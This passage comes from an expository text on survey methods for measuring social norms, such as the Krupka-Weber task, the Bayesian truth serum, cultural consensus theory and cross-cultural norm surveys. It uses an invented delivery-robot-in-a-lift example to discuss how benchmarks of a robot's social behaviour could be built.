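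In the lift example, the hundred riders would first say whether the robot's behaviour was appropriate, then guess how many of them had said yes. If 60 said yes and the average guess were 35, the survey would have directly measured a misunderstanding of 25 percentage points. The doorman would earn his bonus this time by guessing 60, because his guess would be compared with the riders' stated views and not with their guesses.

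The procedure is also easier to understand. Its main weaknesses come from the first step. A yes-or-no question doesn't show whether people find an act mildly or extremely rude, although researchers can replace it with the four ratings. People tend to assume that others share their opinion, so answering the personal question first may influence their guess. If riders give polite answers in the first step, an astute rider will guess those answers in the second, and both figures will be wrong. Charness and colleagues cite a preregistered test by Aycinena and colleagues that found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of this kind.

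### The Bayesian truth serum

Nobody can look inside a rider's head to check a personal view, so there seems to be no way to pay for an honest one. Drazen Prelec proposed a solution in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives their own answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The score for choosing answer k is

log(x_k / y_k)

where x_k is the share of respondents who chose k and y_k is the average share that they predicted (a geometric average). An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

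This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A rider who approves of the robot will usually expect more approval than a disapproving rider does. So she expects the group's average prediction of approval, which includes the disapprovers' low guesses, to be too low and "appropriate" to be surprisingly common. A rider who disapproves can reason the same way about "inappropriate", so both expect to score best by telling the truth.

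Suppose 60% of riders approve and the average prediction was 35%. "Appropriate" then scores ln(0.60/0.35) = +0.54 and "inappropriate" scores ln(0.40/0.65) = −0.49. Riders who honestly disapprove lose points, but they could not have foreseen this, so the loss gave them no reason to lie.

Prelec's proof assumes a large sample, respondents who start from the same background beliefs, and honesty from everyone else. Few riders could follow the formula, so they would have to trust the researchers that honest answers earn the most. The truth serum rewards honest reports of personal views, so a benchmark scored on normative expectations does not need it. It is more promising for questions on which people may hide their real opinion, such as whether a robot should give way to a disabled passenger.

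### Whether the money makes a difference

A designer could save money by not paying respondents a bonus for guessing the most common rating, if they gave the same answers without it. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) cites a 2015 experiment by Veselý in which 270 university students rated offers in the ultimatum game. Paid and unpaid students gave the same ratings.

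König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, reached a similar result with 1,228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some took part in one of four paid versions of the Krupka-Weber task, which differed in how clearly the instructions explained the payment. Others gave their own rating or their guess of most people's rating, without a bonus. The paid and unpaid answers did not differ significantly. The ratings covered an unusually narrow range, from −0.10 to 0.56, while other studies of the same game typically report a range from about −0.80 to 0.90. König-Kersting suspects this was because people saw the eleven acts one at a time in random order, not as a sorted list. Differences between groups are harder to detect when all the ratings are close together, so the experiment is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests.

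*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) did reproduce the clear pattern from 2013. In the study, 751 US adults rated either the standard or the bully game using one of five methods: the Krupka-Weber task with or without a $2 bonus, a guess about the ratings of a separate group with or without the bonus, or a direct rating of social appropriateness. The bonus made no significant difference in either the Krupka-Weber task or the guessing task.

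More worryingly, both studies found that many people don't understand the task. Only 52% of König-Kersting's first group could say afterwards whether they were supposed to give their own opinion or predict other people's. In Huffman and colleagues' experiment, almost half of the people doing the Krupka-Weber task failed a simple question about it on the first attempt, compared with fewer than 10% of those giving direct ratings. Part of the cause is the original instructions, in which researchers ask respondents what they believe is appropriate and then pay them for matching everybody else. When König-Kersting asked explicitly how most people would rate each act, and checked beforehand that participants had understood, 79% described the task correctly.

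Such confusion would hide pluralistic ignorance. Suppose a third of the lift's riders misread the instructions and gave their personal views, which average +0.10. For the overall mean to be −0.20, the riders who understood must have averaged −0.35. König-Kersting points out that this confusion hardly matters in the dictator game, where personal views and normative expectations are nearly the same. The agreement between paid and unpaid versions of that game is therefore weak evidence about cases where personal views and normative expectations differ.

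Fallucchi and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, with 5,114 people in Britain, to look for specific ways that money might help or harm. The first study had 1,105 participants and used three short stories, in which a doctor ignores a beggar, a drug company raises a price when demand grows, and a student takes a lost wallet. Half of the participants could earn £1 for each match, a lot for a task of about five minutes. They spent slightly longer on it (320 seconds, compared with 305) and slightly more of them understood it (60%, compared with 57%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratings of the beggar and wallet stories hardly changed. Paid participants judged the price rise a little more harshly, the opposite of what one would expect if thinking about money made people more tolerant of greed.

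The second study found a case where payment does help. Its 2,512 participants copied out strings of characters and learned whether they had done better or worse than somebody else. They then rated how socially appropriate it would be to give a bonus to the better performer. Among participants who weren't paid for matching others' ratings, the average rating was 0.63 for those who stood to lose the bonus and 0.71 for those who stood to win it. Among those paid for matching, both groups averaged 0.67. The bias was small and didn't appear in the first of the two unpaid rounds, so we shouldn't make too much of it. But the results suggest that self-interest can bias what people report as the norm, and that paying people to match others' ratings can remove this bias.

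In the lift example, this matters if the sample includes staff of the company that owns the robot or residents waiting for parcels. A designer who surveys only uninvolved passengers could probably skip the bonus and spend the money on a larger sample. The comprehension check is worth including in either case.

### Matching on something other than the norm

Respondents can earn the bonus by using any shared cue, so they might coordinate on one that has nothing to do with the norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tried to induce this by putting a row of smiley faces beside the four ratings, from an unhappy red one to a happy green one. In one version, they made the green face bigger than the rest. In a pilot where people only had to pick the same face as everyone else, 88% picked the big green one, so it was a strong focal point.

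They then had 773 people rate the dictator game with no faces, with equal faces or with the oversized face. The faces did not change ratings of giving half or less, where the norm is clear. For giving more than half, where people disagree about what is appropriate, a few more respondents seemed to follow the faces. The published version, *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021), covers two series of experiments with more than 3,000 people and concludes that the method is robust, especially where expectations are clear. According to Charness and colleagues, the small distortion did not reappear in the second series.

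More natural cues haven't caused much trouble either. In Fallucchi and colleagues' story about the beggar, the doctor had read an article that called ignoring beggars "very socially appropriate", the exact wording of one of the ratings. Paid participants were no more likely than unpaid ones to follow it (means of 0.29 and 0.28). Still, it would be sensible to keep such phrases out of a vignette about a robot, and to mention a "Robots give way" sign in the lift only if the real lift has one.

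Respondents could also coordinate on what suits people in their own position. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tested this with 114 students in Maastricht. Of these, 38 had no part in the game they rated. The other 76 had just played it, half as A and half as B, and earned €10 if their rating matched that of a randomly chosen person who had played the same role. The students in role A rated keeping all the money about as inappropriate as the others did, even though they could have matched each other by rating it as fine. Their mean rating was −0.86, compared with −0.84 from the students in role B and −0.81 from the uninvolved students.

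None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. But with 38 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, several times the size of the bias that Fallucchi and colleagues later found in unpaid ratings. The result makes a large gap between residents and passengers less likely, but a survey about the lift should still record which group each respondent belongs to.

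### Comparing the methods directly

Lane and colleagues (2023) compared the Krupka-Weber method with a version of the two-step method that used the same four ratings. Charness and colleagues report that the two methods gave consistent results, and suggest that the shared rating scale may partly explain this. If so, a designer's choice of scale could matter as much as their choice of method.

Two other comparisons reached different conclusions about which method best predicts behaviour. Aycinena and colleagues (2024) compared the Krupka-Weber method, the two-step method and a newer method in which people predict how others would distribute tokens among the acts. All three identified norms that the researchers could confirm from outside evidence, and the Krupka-Weber ratings predicted choices best. Huffman and colleagues found that direct ratings predicted behaviour better and also separated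 giving from taking more sharply. For divisions that left A with more than half, ratings of the bully game were lower by 0.43 when people rated the acts directly and by 0.22 under the paid Krupka-Weber method. One explanation is that people who have to guess one another's guesses become cautious and focus more on the final sums of money, which are easy to agree on.

Huffman and colleagues found only weak evidence that direct ratings predict better than the paid Krupka-Weber task. The direct ratings scored 417.8 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and the paid task scored 419.6. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as too small to separate two models. The direct question also defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is correct, so the answers weren't purely personal views. The difference in sharpness between the two methods is more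 useful to a benchmark designer. If two of the robot's acts get the same rating in a paid survey, the method may have blurred a real difference between them.

### Everyday acts, video and robots

Most of these tests used the dictator game, which has an unusually clear norm and involves no noise, crowding or eye contact. There is less evidence for everyday acts, but it is encouraging. Fallucchi and colleagues took their stories about the beggar and the wallet from Lane and colleagues' study. Krupka and Weber cite a follow-up with Rachel Croson on tipping and punctuality, in which ratings varied between populations in line with differences in their norms already known from other evidence. Another early study measured what financial advisers and their supervisors considered appropriate behaviour towards clients. These studies show that people can do the task and give sensible answers outside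 the laboratory game, but not that the method would correctly measure a divided norm about how close a robot may stand.

All of these experiments described the acts in words. Of the studies discussed so far, Niszczota and Antoniou's experiment on language models as delegates comes closest to paid prediction about a robot. Video should work in principle, because respondents can predict one another's ratings of a clip just as they can for a sentence. It might even help, since respondents wouldn't have to guess what distance others had imagined. But people have to watch clips one after another, and König-Kersting's flat ratings may have come from showing acts separately, so respondents should probably see all the clips before they rate any of them.

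A pilot could randomly assign riders to text or video and to a bonus or no bonus. With about 175 people in each of the four groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between any two groups' mean ratings, assuming the ratings vary about as much as in the lift example. That difference is half the gap between the riders' personal views and their predictions.

### Annotation, vignette survey or paid prediction

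The bonus depends on a single randomly drawn act, so having people rate more acts doesn't make it more expensive. Huffman and colleagues paid each person $3 for taking part and $2 for a match, and each person rated eleven acts. At those rates, a hundred riders would cost $300 without the bonus, or $410 with it if 55% of them matched, as in the lift example. That is about $27 per act without the bonus and $37 with it, before the survey platform's fees. By comparison, two annotators at EgoNormia's rate of $0.40 per answer cost $0.80 per clip.

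| | Annotation | Vignette survey | Paid prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What a few selected people judge to be right in a scene | Personal views, often mixed with normative expectations unless the question separates them | Normative expectations about a named group |
| Approximate cost | $0.80 per clip with two annotators; more with trained staff | $27 per act with 100 respondents | $37 per act with 100 respondents |
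| Typical failure | Too few people to tell a divided scene from a settled one | Respondents from the wrong group, missing physical detail, polite answers | Respondents misunderstand the task, or coordinate on another cue where the norm is unclear |
| Under pluralistic ignorance | Usually records the annotators' own views, so it can miss the norm | Finds the private majority view if the question asks for it | Finds the norm that people believe in, but needs personal views alongside to reveal the mistake |
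| Best suited to | Large numbers of scenes on which nearly everyone agrees | Finding out what people would themselves accept | Testing whether an act breaks a group's norm |

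## Measuring a norm when people disagree

Annotation, vignette surveys and paid prediction can all produce a split vote. Suppose we ask a hundred riders what the delivery robot should do when four people are boarding the lift and there is room for one more. Sixty say it should get in last, and forty say it should wait for the next lift. (As before, these figures are invented.) A benchmark could label "get in last" as correct because most riders chose it, but whether that is a good label depends on why the riders disagree.

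### Four explanations for a split vote

1. *No norm exists.* Riders don't expect anything in particular of a robot in a lift, so each of them answers by taste or almost at random.
2. *One norm permits several acts.* Nearly everyone thinks both acts are fine, and the riders split only because the question made them pick one.
3. *Two groups hold different norms.* For example, residents expect the robot to get on with its delivery, while visitors expect it to give way.
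4. *People are unsure what the norm is.* They think there is a right way for the robot to behave, but it is new in the building and they don't know what the others expect of it.

Asking for a separate rating of each act helps. If 95 riders approve of getting in and 95 approve of waiting, one norm permits both. But suppose that 50 approve of getting in and 50 approve of waiting. Very different populations would give these totals:

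| | Approve of both | Only of getting in | Only of waiting | Of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed camps | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tolerant and intolerant riders | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Unrelated answers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The opposed camps disagree about what the robot should do. The intolerant riders object to both acts, perhaps because they don't want a robot in the building at all. We would expect unrelated answers if there were no norm or if people were guessing. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance*, make the same point about blowing one's nose in public and sniffing, where the share of people who accept each act doesn't show how many accept one and reject the other. A designer should therefore keep each respondent's full set of answers and check whether the camps match a known difference between people, such as whether they live in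 the building.

Researchers need to ask other questions to tell whether riders have no norm or are unsure what it is. Charness and colleagues warn that asking people to name the one right act can produce a false positive, an apparent norm where people are indifferent. The Krupka-Weber scale has no neutral rating, and adding one would let people report indifference. Charness and colleagues cite a test by Aycinena and colleagues in which people seemed to use a neutral rating to report real neutrality. Researchers can also ask how sure respondents are of each guess, and repeat the survey a few weeks later to see whose answers change.

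| Explanation | Separate ratings of the two acts | Predictions about other riders | Answers a few weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm exists | Mostly neutral | Confident that others don't mind | Still neutral |
| One norm permits both | Both appropriate | Others approve of both | Stable |
| Two groups, two norms | Riders who approve of one act tend to reject the other | Two camps, or only the rider's own camp | Stable |
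| People are unsure | Mixed, with little pattern | Spread out, with low confidence | Often different |

Real data will often fit more than one row. For instance, the residents may have a settled norm while the visitors are guessing.

### The return potential model

Much of a robot's behaviour varies by degree, such as how fast it drives or how close it comes to people. The psychologist Jay Jackson developed the return potential model for such behaviour in the 1960s. Researchers ask people how much they approve or disapprove of several amounts of a behaviour, then plot the mean rating against the amount. The "return" is the approval or disapproval that someone can expect from the group.

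Suppose a hundred riders watch clips of the robot passing a person in the building's lobby at six distances. They rate each clip on the four-point scale, scored from −1 to 1 as in the Krupka-Weber method:

| Passing distance | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 72 | 26 | 2 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.33 |
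| 0.6 m | 4 | 72 | 24 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 m | 0 | 15 | 60 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1.2 m | 0 | 3 | 39 | 58 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 m | 5 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1.8 m | 40 | 15 | 15 | 30 | −0.10 | 0.85 |

The highest point of the curve is the ideal, here 1.2 metres. The range of tolerable behaviour is the stretch where the curve lies above zero. If we draw straight lines between the points, it starts at

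0.6 + 0.3 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.70 m

and ends at

1.5 + 0.3 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 1.73 m

The average height of the curve, ignoring plus and minus signs, is 0.42. Jackson called this the "intensity" of the norm, and a value near zero suggests that people don't much care. He called the degree of agreement "crystallisation", and we can judge it from the standard deviations.

The mean is slightly negative at both 0.6 and 1.8 metres, but for different reasons. At 0.6 metres, 96 riders chose one of the two middle ratings, so they agree that this distance is borderline. At 1.8 metres, 70 riders chose one of the extremes. Some may appreciate the extra space, while others object that the robot has moved into the path of oncoming people. The upper limit of the tolerable range is therefore disputed, and it would be better to draw a separate curve for each group.

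Charness and colleagues point out that ratings have less room to vary when their mean is near an end of the scale. The standard deviation can reach 1 when the mean is zero, but can't exceed 0.60 when the mean is −0.80. The agreement about 0.3 metres is therefore partly due to the scale.

For a benchmark, the tolerable range is probably the most useful result, because a robot that passes someone at a tolerable 0.9 metres shouldn't lose a point for missing the ideal distance. But a curve close to zero can mean either that nobody cares or that two camps' ratings cancel out, so one should always read the intensity together with the spread. A distance halfway between two camps' ideals may please neither camp. In an experiment on cooperation by Dimant and co-authors, most people who faced a polarised group preferred an extreme action to an intermediate one, even though the extreme action was riskier.

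### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who asks villagers about local customs doesn't know the right answers in advance, or which villagers know them. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed a way to estimate both. Their idea was that people who know the answers agree with one another more often than people who guess.

For yes-or-no questions, the theory assumes that respondent i knows the group's answer with probability Dᵢ, called their competence, and otherwise guesses yes or no with equal probability. The respondent is then right with probability (1 + Dᵢ)/2. Two respondents agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

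mᵢⱼ = (1 + Dᵢ)(1 + Dⱼ)/4 + (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/4 = (1 + DᵢDⱼ)/2

which gives

DᵢDⱼ = 2mᵢⱼ − 1

The right-hand side contains only the observed agreement. Suppose the riders judge several dozen scenes, each of which splits them 60 to 40 as the original lift scene did. Any two of them will agree on about 52% of the scenes, so

DᵢDⱼ = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04

If the two are equally competent, each has a competence of √0.04 = 0.2. They behave as if they knew a shared answer one time in five and tossed a coin the rest of the time. If 90% of people gave the same answer to each scene, two riders would agree 82% of the time. The product of their competences would then be 0.64, and each rider's competence would be 0.8.

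With more respondents, researchers put the corrected agreement of every pair in a table and estimate each person's competence, D, using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain the pattern. They then work out the most probable answer to each question, weighting each respondent's vote by ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)). A competence of 0.8 gives a weight of 2.20, more than five times the 0.41 for a competence of 0.2.

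The same analysis tests whether the respondents share one culture. Each dimension has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement that dimension accounts for. By the usual rule of thumb, they do share one culture if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second largest and nobody has a clearly negative competence.

This rule is quite lenient. If two equally large and equally competent camps hold the same answer on a share s of the questions and opposite answers on the rest, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is s/(1 − s), apart from sampling noise. Camps that agree on half of the questions have a ratio of 1 and fail the test, while camps that agree on 80% have a ratio of 4 and pass, although they hold opposite norms on one question in five. If residents and visitors were such camps, a benchmark built on their pooled answers would have the wrong label for one group or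 the other in every scene where they disagree. It therefore makes sense to compare known groups scene by scene even when the pooled answers pass the test.

A more basic problem is that the theory assumes people who dissent don't know the norm. That is reasonable for the visitor on the bus, who didn't know what the regular riders expected, but not for the 40 riders who want the robot to wait, if they know exactly what their own group expects. Given enough riders, the procedure would still produce a confident answer for every 60–40 scene, but it would be misleading to call those answers shared. The assumption about guessing can also fail, because people who call everything appropriate will agree with one another even if they know nothing about the norms. The survey should therefore include roughly as many unacceptable acts as acceptable ones.

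### Tokens for uncertain respondents

Respondents choose one rating in the Krupka-Weber method, so someone who is 55% sure of a rating gives the same answer as someone who is certain. In a 2025 study by Robert Schmidt, described by Charness and colleagues, each respondent distributed 100 tokens across the four ratings of an act. They earned €0.20 for each token they had placed on the rating that received the most tokens on average. Schmidt found that people followed norms less when they were less certain of them.

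The payment doesn't obviously encourage people to spread their tokens. Suppose a rider thinks there is a 60% chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will win and a 40% chance that "somewhat appropriate" will. If she places x tokens on the first of these and the rest on the second, her average payment is

€0.20 × [0.6x + 0.4(100 − x)] = €8 + €0.04x

On average, she would earn €10.40 from a 60–40 split and €12 from placing all 100 tokens on the likelier rating, because each token she moves there adds four cents. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, would therefore put all the tokens on one rating and reveal no more than in the Krupka-Weber task.

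*Point Beauty Contest* (Schmidt, 2019) proves this for an earlier version of the game. The proof relies on most people being risk-averse, meaning they accept a lower average payment to reduce the chance of earning nothing. Schmidt shows that such people will place more tokens on the ratings they consider more likely. He also measured risk attitudes by having participants choose among eight lotteries. Participants spread their tokens unevenly in 90.8% of 780 decisions and placed them all on one option in 9.1%. Those who had picked one of the two riskiest lotteries placed all their tokens on one option in 22.4% of their decisions, compared with 3.0% for the rest.

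So the method works roughly as intended, but the number of tokens is not a probability. With the same 60–40 belief, a moderately cautious rider might place 60 tokens on the more likely rating, a very cautious one 53, and a gambler 100. A designer who wants to compare how unsure different people are also needs the lottery task. Comparing scenes is easier because the same riders judge each one, with the same attitudes to risk.

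One everyday situation in Schmidt's test was keeping the money when a cashier returns too much change. People who had to choose a single rating disagreed about what most others would choose: 47% picked one of the two "appropriate" ratings and 54% one of the two "inappropriate" ones (percentages are rounded). The token version gave almost the same mean, −0.01 compared with −0.03. Across the ten questions, however, tokens generally produced ratings closer to zero, and for three questions the difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. A benchmark should therefore not mix the two formats. Tokens need fewer participants. In simulations based on Schmidt's data, 30 people using tokens estimated a mean about as precisely as 50 who each chose one rating.

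### The quadratic scoring rule

The quadratic scoring rule gives risk-neutral people a reason to report their uncertainty. In the version that Charness and colleagues describe, one set of participants says what a person should do, and another set distributes ten points across the possible answers to show how likely they think each one is. The payment is

Q = α + 2βpⱼ − βΣpᵢ²

where pⱼ is the share of points on the answer that turns out to be true, and the sum runs over all the answers. The last term makes it costly to concentrate the points. Suppose α = β = 0.5, in dollars, and a respondent puts 60% on one answer and 40% on another. The sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If the first answer is true, the payment is 0.5 + 0.60 − 0.26 = $0.84. If the second is true, it is 0.5 + 0.40 − 0.26 = $0.64.

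For someone who really believes that the chances are 60 and 40, the options compare as follows:

| Points on the two answers | Payment if the first is true | Payment if the second is true | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.60 |
| 60% and 40% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.76 |
| 50% and 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

The honest report earns the most on average, but only one cent more than an even split, so a cautious respondent may well prefer the even split, which has no risk. The quadratic rule therefore relies on people being risk-neutral, whereas Schmidt's tokens rely on them being risk-averse.

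The rule also requires a fact to check the prediction against. There is no such fact about whether the robot's behaviour is appropriate, but researchers can draw one rider from an earlier survey and check the prediction against her answer. Respondents are then predicting other people's stated views.

Tokens and the quadratic rule measure different things in a divided group. Suppose a rider knows that 60% of the others approve of the robot and expects "appropriate" to be the most common answer. She would place all her tokens on it, however large the minority. Panizza and colleagues object to a similar game because it rewards players for ignoring minority views. Under the quadratic rule she would report 60–40, because the drawn rider might belong to the minority. But somebody with only a vague hunch would also report 60–40. Spread-out tokens therefore suggest uncertainty about the most common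 answer, while spread-out points could reflect either uncertainty or a division that the respondent knows well. In the version that Charness and colleagues describe, respondents also state how confident they are, which helps to separate the two.

### Several norms in one simple game

Researchers have usually treated the dictator game, in which A divides money with B, as having one clear norm of equal division. Panizza and colleagues tested this with a method that allows for several norms. Their 820 US participants could specify up to ten norms, rating every available act as appropriate, neutral or inappropriate under each. Participants then guessed how many people out of 100 held each norm. Their chance of winning a prize equalled the overlap between their guesses and the average guesses. For example, if someone guessed 70 and 30 for two norms and the averages were 60 and 40, the overlap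 was 60 + 30, giving a 90% chance.

Participants drew four to five norms on average in both the dictator game and a more complicated three-player game. In the standard dictator game, only 15% drew a single norm, and 40% drew norms with no appropriate act in common. On average, participants assigned no single norm more than 41 of the 100 people in any of the four versions of the games.

I suspect this overstates how many norms people perceive. Inviting people to draw up to ten may prompt them to think of more than one, and some of the drawings differed only in how harshly they rated the same breaches. In the standard three-player game, participants together drew 77 of the 81 possible patterns, which looks more like noise than like 77 norms. Panizza and colleagues did show that the drawings weren't purely random, since some patterns were far more common than others, but that is weak evidence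 that people perceive so many norms. It seems safer to conclude that most people expect some disagreement even here, which an average conceals.

Charness and colleagues also discuss a panel study of adolescents, which found several norms using the ordinary Krupka-Weber method. The 1,468 participants, in Northern Ireland and Colombia, rated the dictator game twice, ten weeks apart. The average ratings peaked, as usual, at the equal split. But when the researchers grouped participants by their whole set of ratings, a model with five types fitted best. One type rated all unequal splits about equally badly, while another generally rated A's choice more highly the more A gave away. About half of the participants fitted a different type the second time, so many of them were probably unsure of the norm rather than committed to one view of it. Participants were 11 to 15 years old, and adults may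 be more settled.

### How NormLens sorted its images

The image benchmark NormLens keeps annotators' disagreements in the dataset. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, paired photographs with actions, such as reading a book while driving. Five annotators judged whether each action was wrong, okay or impossible in the scene, and explained why. A language model had generated the actions, all of which were meant to be wrong, but annotators judged the action wrong in only 187 of the 934 situations on which they were unanimous.

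Another 1,049 situations received two different answers and formed a separate medium-agreement set. The remaining 230 received all three. Han and colleagues left these out of the scoring but planned to release them for further study.

Some of this disagreement is about what could physically happen in the picture, not about norms. One of the two answers was "impossible" in 727 of the 1,049 medium-agreement situations, so the annotators differed at least partly over what could happen. They split between wrong and okay in only the other 322. Five annotators are also too few to sort situations reliably. Even if 90% of people share a view, five randomly chosen annotators will disagree 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵), so many strong norms will end up in the medium-agreement set.

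NormLens counts a model's answer as correct if at least one annotator gave it. This makes the medium-agreement set much easier, because a random guess is right 66.6% of the time there, compared with 33.3% on the unanimous set. GPT-4, given a text description of each image, scored 74.7% on the unanimous set and 85.9% on the medium-agreement set. But it covered 62% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score on the unanimous set and 58% on the medium-agreement set, so it did not actually do better where people disagreed.

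### What a benchmark can do with a divided scene

Designers can leave a scene out of the score when respondents are divided on it. This is right when no norm exists, because the model then has nothing to get wrong, and it is sensible as a temporary measure when respondents are too unsure to say what the norm is. The scene and its answers should stay in the published dataset so that researchers can return to them once riders have lived with the robot for a year.

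Keeping the full distribution of answers suits a population with two norms, because it preserves the minority's view. It also lets other researchers apply a different scoring rule later. But the designer should store a separate distribution for each group, because a pooled 60–40 split may describe neither the residents nor the visitors. Keeping the full distribution requires about a hundred respondents per scene. The robot must still choose an action, and a model can predict a 60–40 split perfectly without indicating whether it would get into the lift.

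When a norm permits several acts, the benchmark should accept all of them, since a robot may be unable to carry out the most popular one. The NormLens rule is too generous for this purpose because a single careless annotator can make an answer count as correct. I would accept an act only if the share of the reference group that rates it as appropriate is above 50% even after subtracting the margin of error. With 100 raters, 60 approvals would narrowly qualify and 58 would not. The benchmark should also report what a random guess would score.

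A model could also earn credit for asking, which makes most sense when people are unsure or divided and the person affected is in front of the robot. In the small lift pilot described earlier, respondents ranked speaking to the person as the best option when the robot was carrying urgent mail. To stop a model from scoring well by asking about everything, including whether to let passengers out before it boards, designers can have riders rate the question as one more act in each scene. Riders might welcome "Is there room for me?" in a crowded lift and find it irritating in an empty one. The test should also supply a reply and score what the robot does next, because a robot that asks, hears "please wait" and boards anyway has behaved worse than one that never asked.

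## Measuring norms in more than one culture

A company that sells its delivery robot in Osaka, Houston and Riyadh needs to know in which of these cities the robot may squeeze into a nearly full lift. If it ran the same survey in all three and the ratings differed, the cause might be the translation, the choice of respondents or how they use the rating scale, rather than a difference in norms.

Two large surveys of everyday behaviour have faced these problems. For *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand and colleagues questioned 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which repeated much of that survey twenty years later with 25,422 people in 90 societies.

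### Making the ratings comparable

Both surveys cross a list of behaviours with a list of situations, like the American surveys of 1974 and 2023. Gelfand and colleagues adapted this design for 33 nations as follows:

1. *Collect candidates.* Six people wrote down everything they did in 24 hours, and four people with multicultural backgrounds added to the list. This gave 34 behaviours and 35 situations. The team left out acts such as running, which nobody can do on a bus.
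2. *Test the list in each nation.* Local focus groups discussed whether each item could be translated, whether it was relevant there and whether it had more than one meaning. The final list had 12 behaviours and 15 situations, or 180 scenarios.
3. *Translate, then translate back.* One translator put the survey into the local language, and a second put it back into English without seeing the original. The two then discussed any differences.
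4. *Recruit similar people everywhere.* The team aimed for about 200 people per nation, half of them students and half working adults.
5. *Correct for rating habits.* In some countries people choose extreme ratings, or agree with statements, more readily than in others. The team therefore subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers.

A drawback of the second step is that the final list includes talking, eating and laughing, but nothing like wearing shoes indoors, which breaks a firm rule in some countries and no rule in others. A robot benchmark should therefore combine a common set of scenes, for comparison, with local scenes written by people who live in each place.

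Researchers can't ask about every act in every country. To satisfy local ethics reviews, the Global Study left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. If people in Kuwait disapprove of kissing in public, leaving it out makes the country look more permissive than it is. A fair comparison of two countries uses only the acts that people rated in both.

Neither survey had a representative sample. For example, Gelfand and colleagues' figures for France come from 111 people who answered in English, two-thirds of them students. Across the nations they surveyed, students' scores for the strictness of their country's norms had a correlation of 0.83 with working adults' scores, so student samples would put the nations in roughly the right order, even if students are more permissive than everyone else. In the Global Study, students' ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with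 the full sample's, but students made up most of that sample, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

Correcting for rating habits can also remove real differences between cultures. Suppose riders in one city rate four acts 5, 4, 3 and 2, and riders in another rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting each city's average leaves both with 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. That is right if riders in the second city just prefer lower numbers, but wrong if they really are stricter. Gelfand and colleagues averaged over the whole survey, which was mostly ratings of appropriateness, so their correction could have hidden such differences. They report that their results were much the same without it. It is safer to add a dozen questions unrelated to manners and subtract the average of those instead.

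Careless answers are also more common in some places than in others. The Global Study included attention checks, such as a question that told people to tick both "very interested" and "extremely interested". Only 15,599 participants passed the checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Excluding everyone who failed would shrink some national samples far more than others, so the researchers ran their main analyses both with and without them and got similar results.

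### Tight and loose cultures

Gelfand and colleagues call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates more. To measure tightness, they asked people how much they agreed with six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". Scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine, the loosest, to 12.3 in Pakistan, the tightest. The United States scored 5.1, Britain 6.9, Japan 8.6, Norway 9.5 and Singapore 10.4.

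They also averaged each nation's 180 appropriateness ratings to see how much its everyday situations restrict what people may do. Tighter nations tended to have more restrictive situations (one sentence in the printed article states the reverse). The correlation was 0.55, so tightness accounts for about 30% of the variation between nations in how restrictive situations are. Japan's higher tightness score is therefore not enough reason to label a scene "unacceptable in Japan, acceptable in America."

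Nationality is even less informative about an individual passenger. It explained 13% of the differences between individuals in how tight they considered their country, and 31% in how restrictive they considered everyday situations.

### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

For the Global Study, researchers combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations, including a bus, a restaurant and a funeral, to make 150 scenarios. They dropped the lift, which Gelfand and colleagues had included. Between July 2023 and May 2024, each participant rated a random subset of the scenarios on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). On average, 54 people in each society rated each scenario, but the number ranged from 1 to 217, so some national figures are very unreliable.

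Acts that people in one country rated as inappropriate usually got low ratings in other countries too, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that this similarity surprised the researchers, since discussions of norms tend to concentrate on cultural differences.

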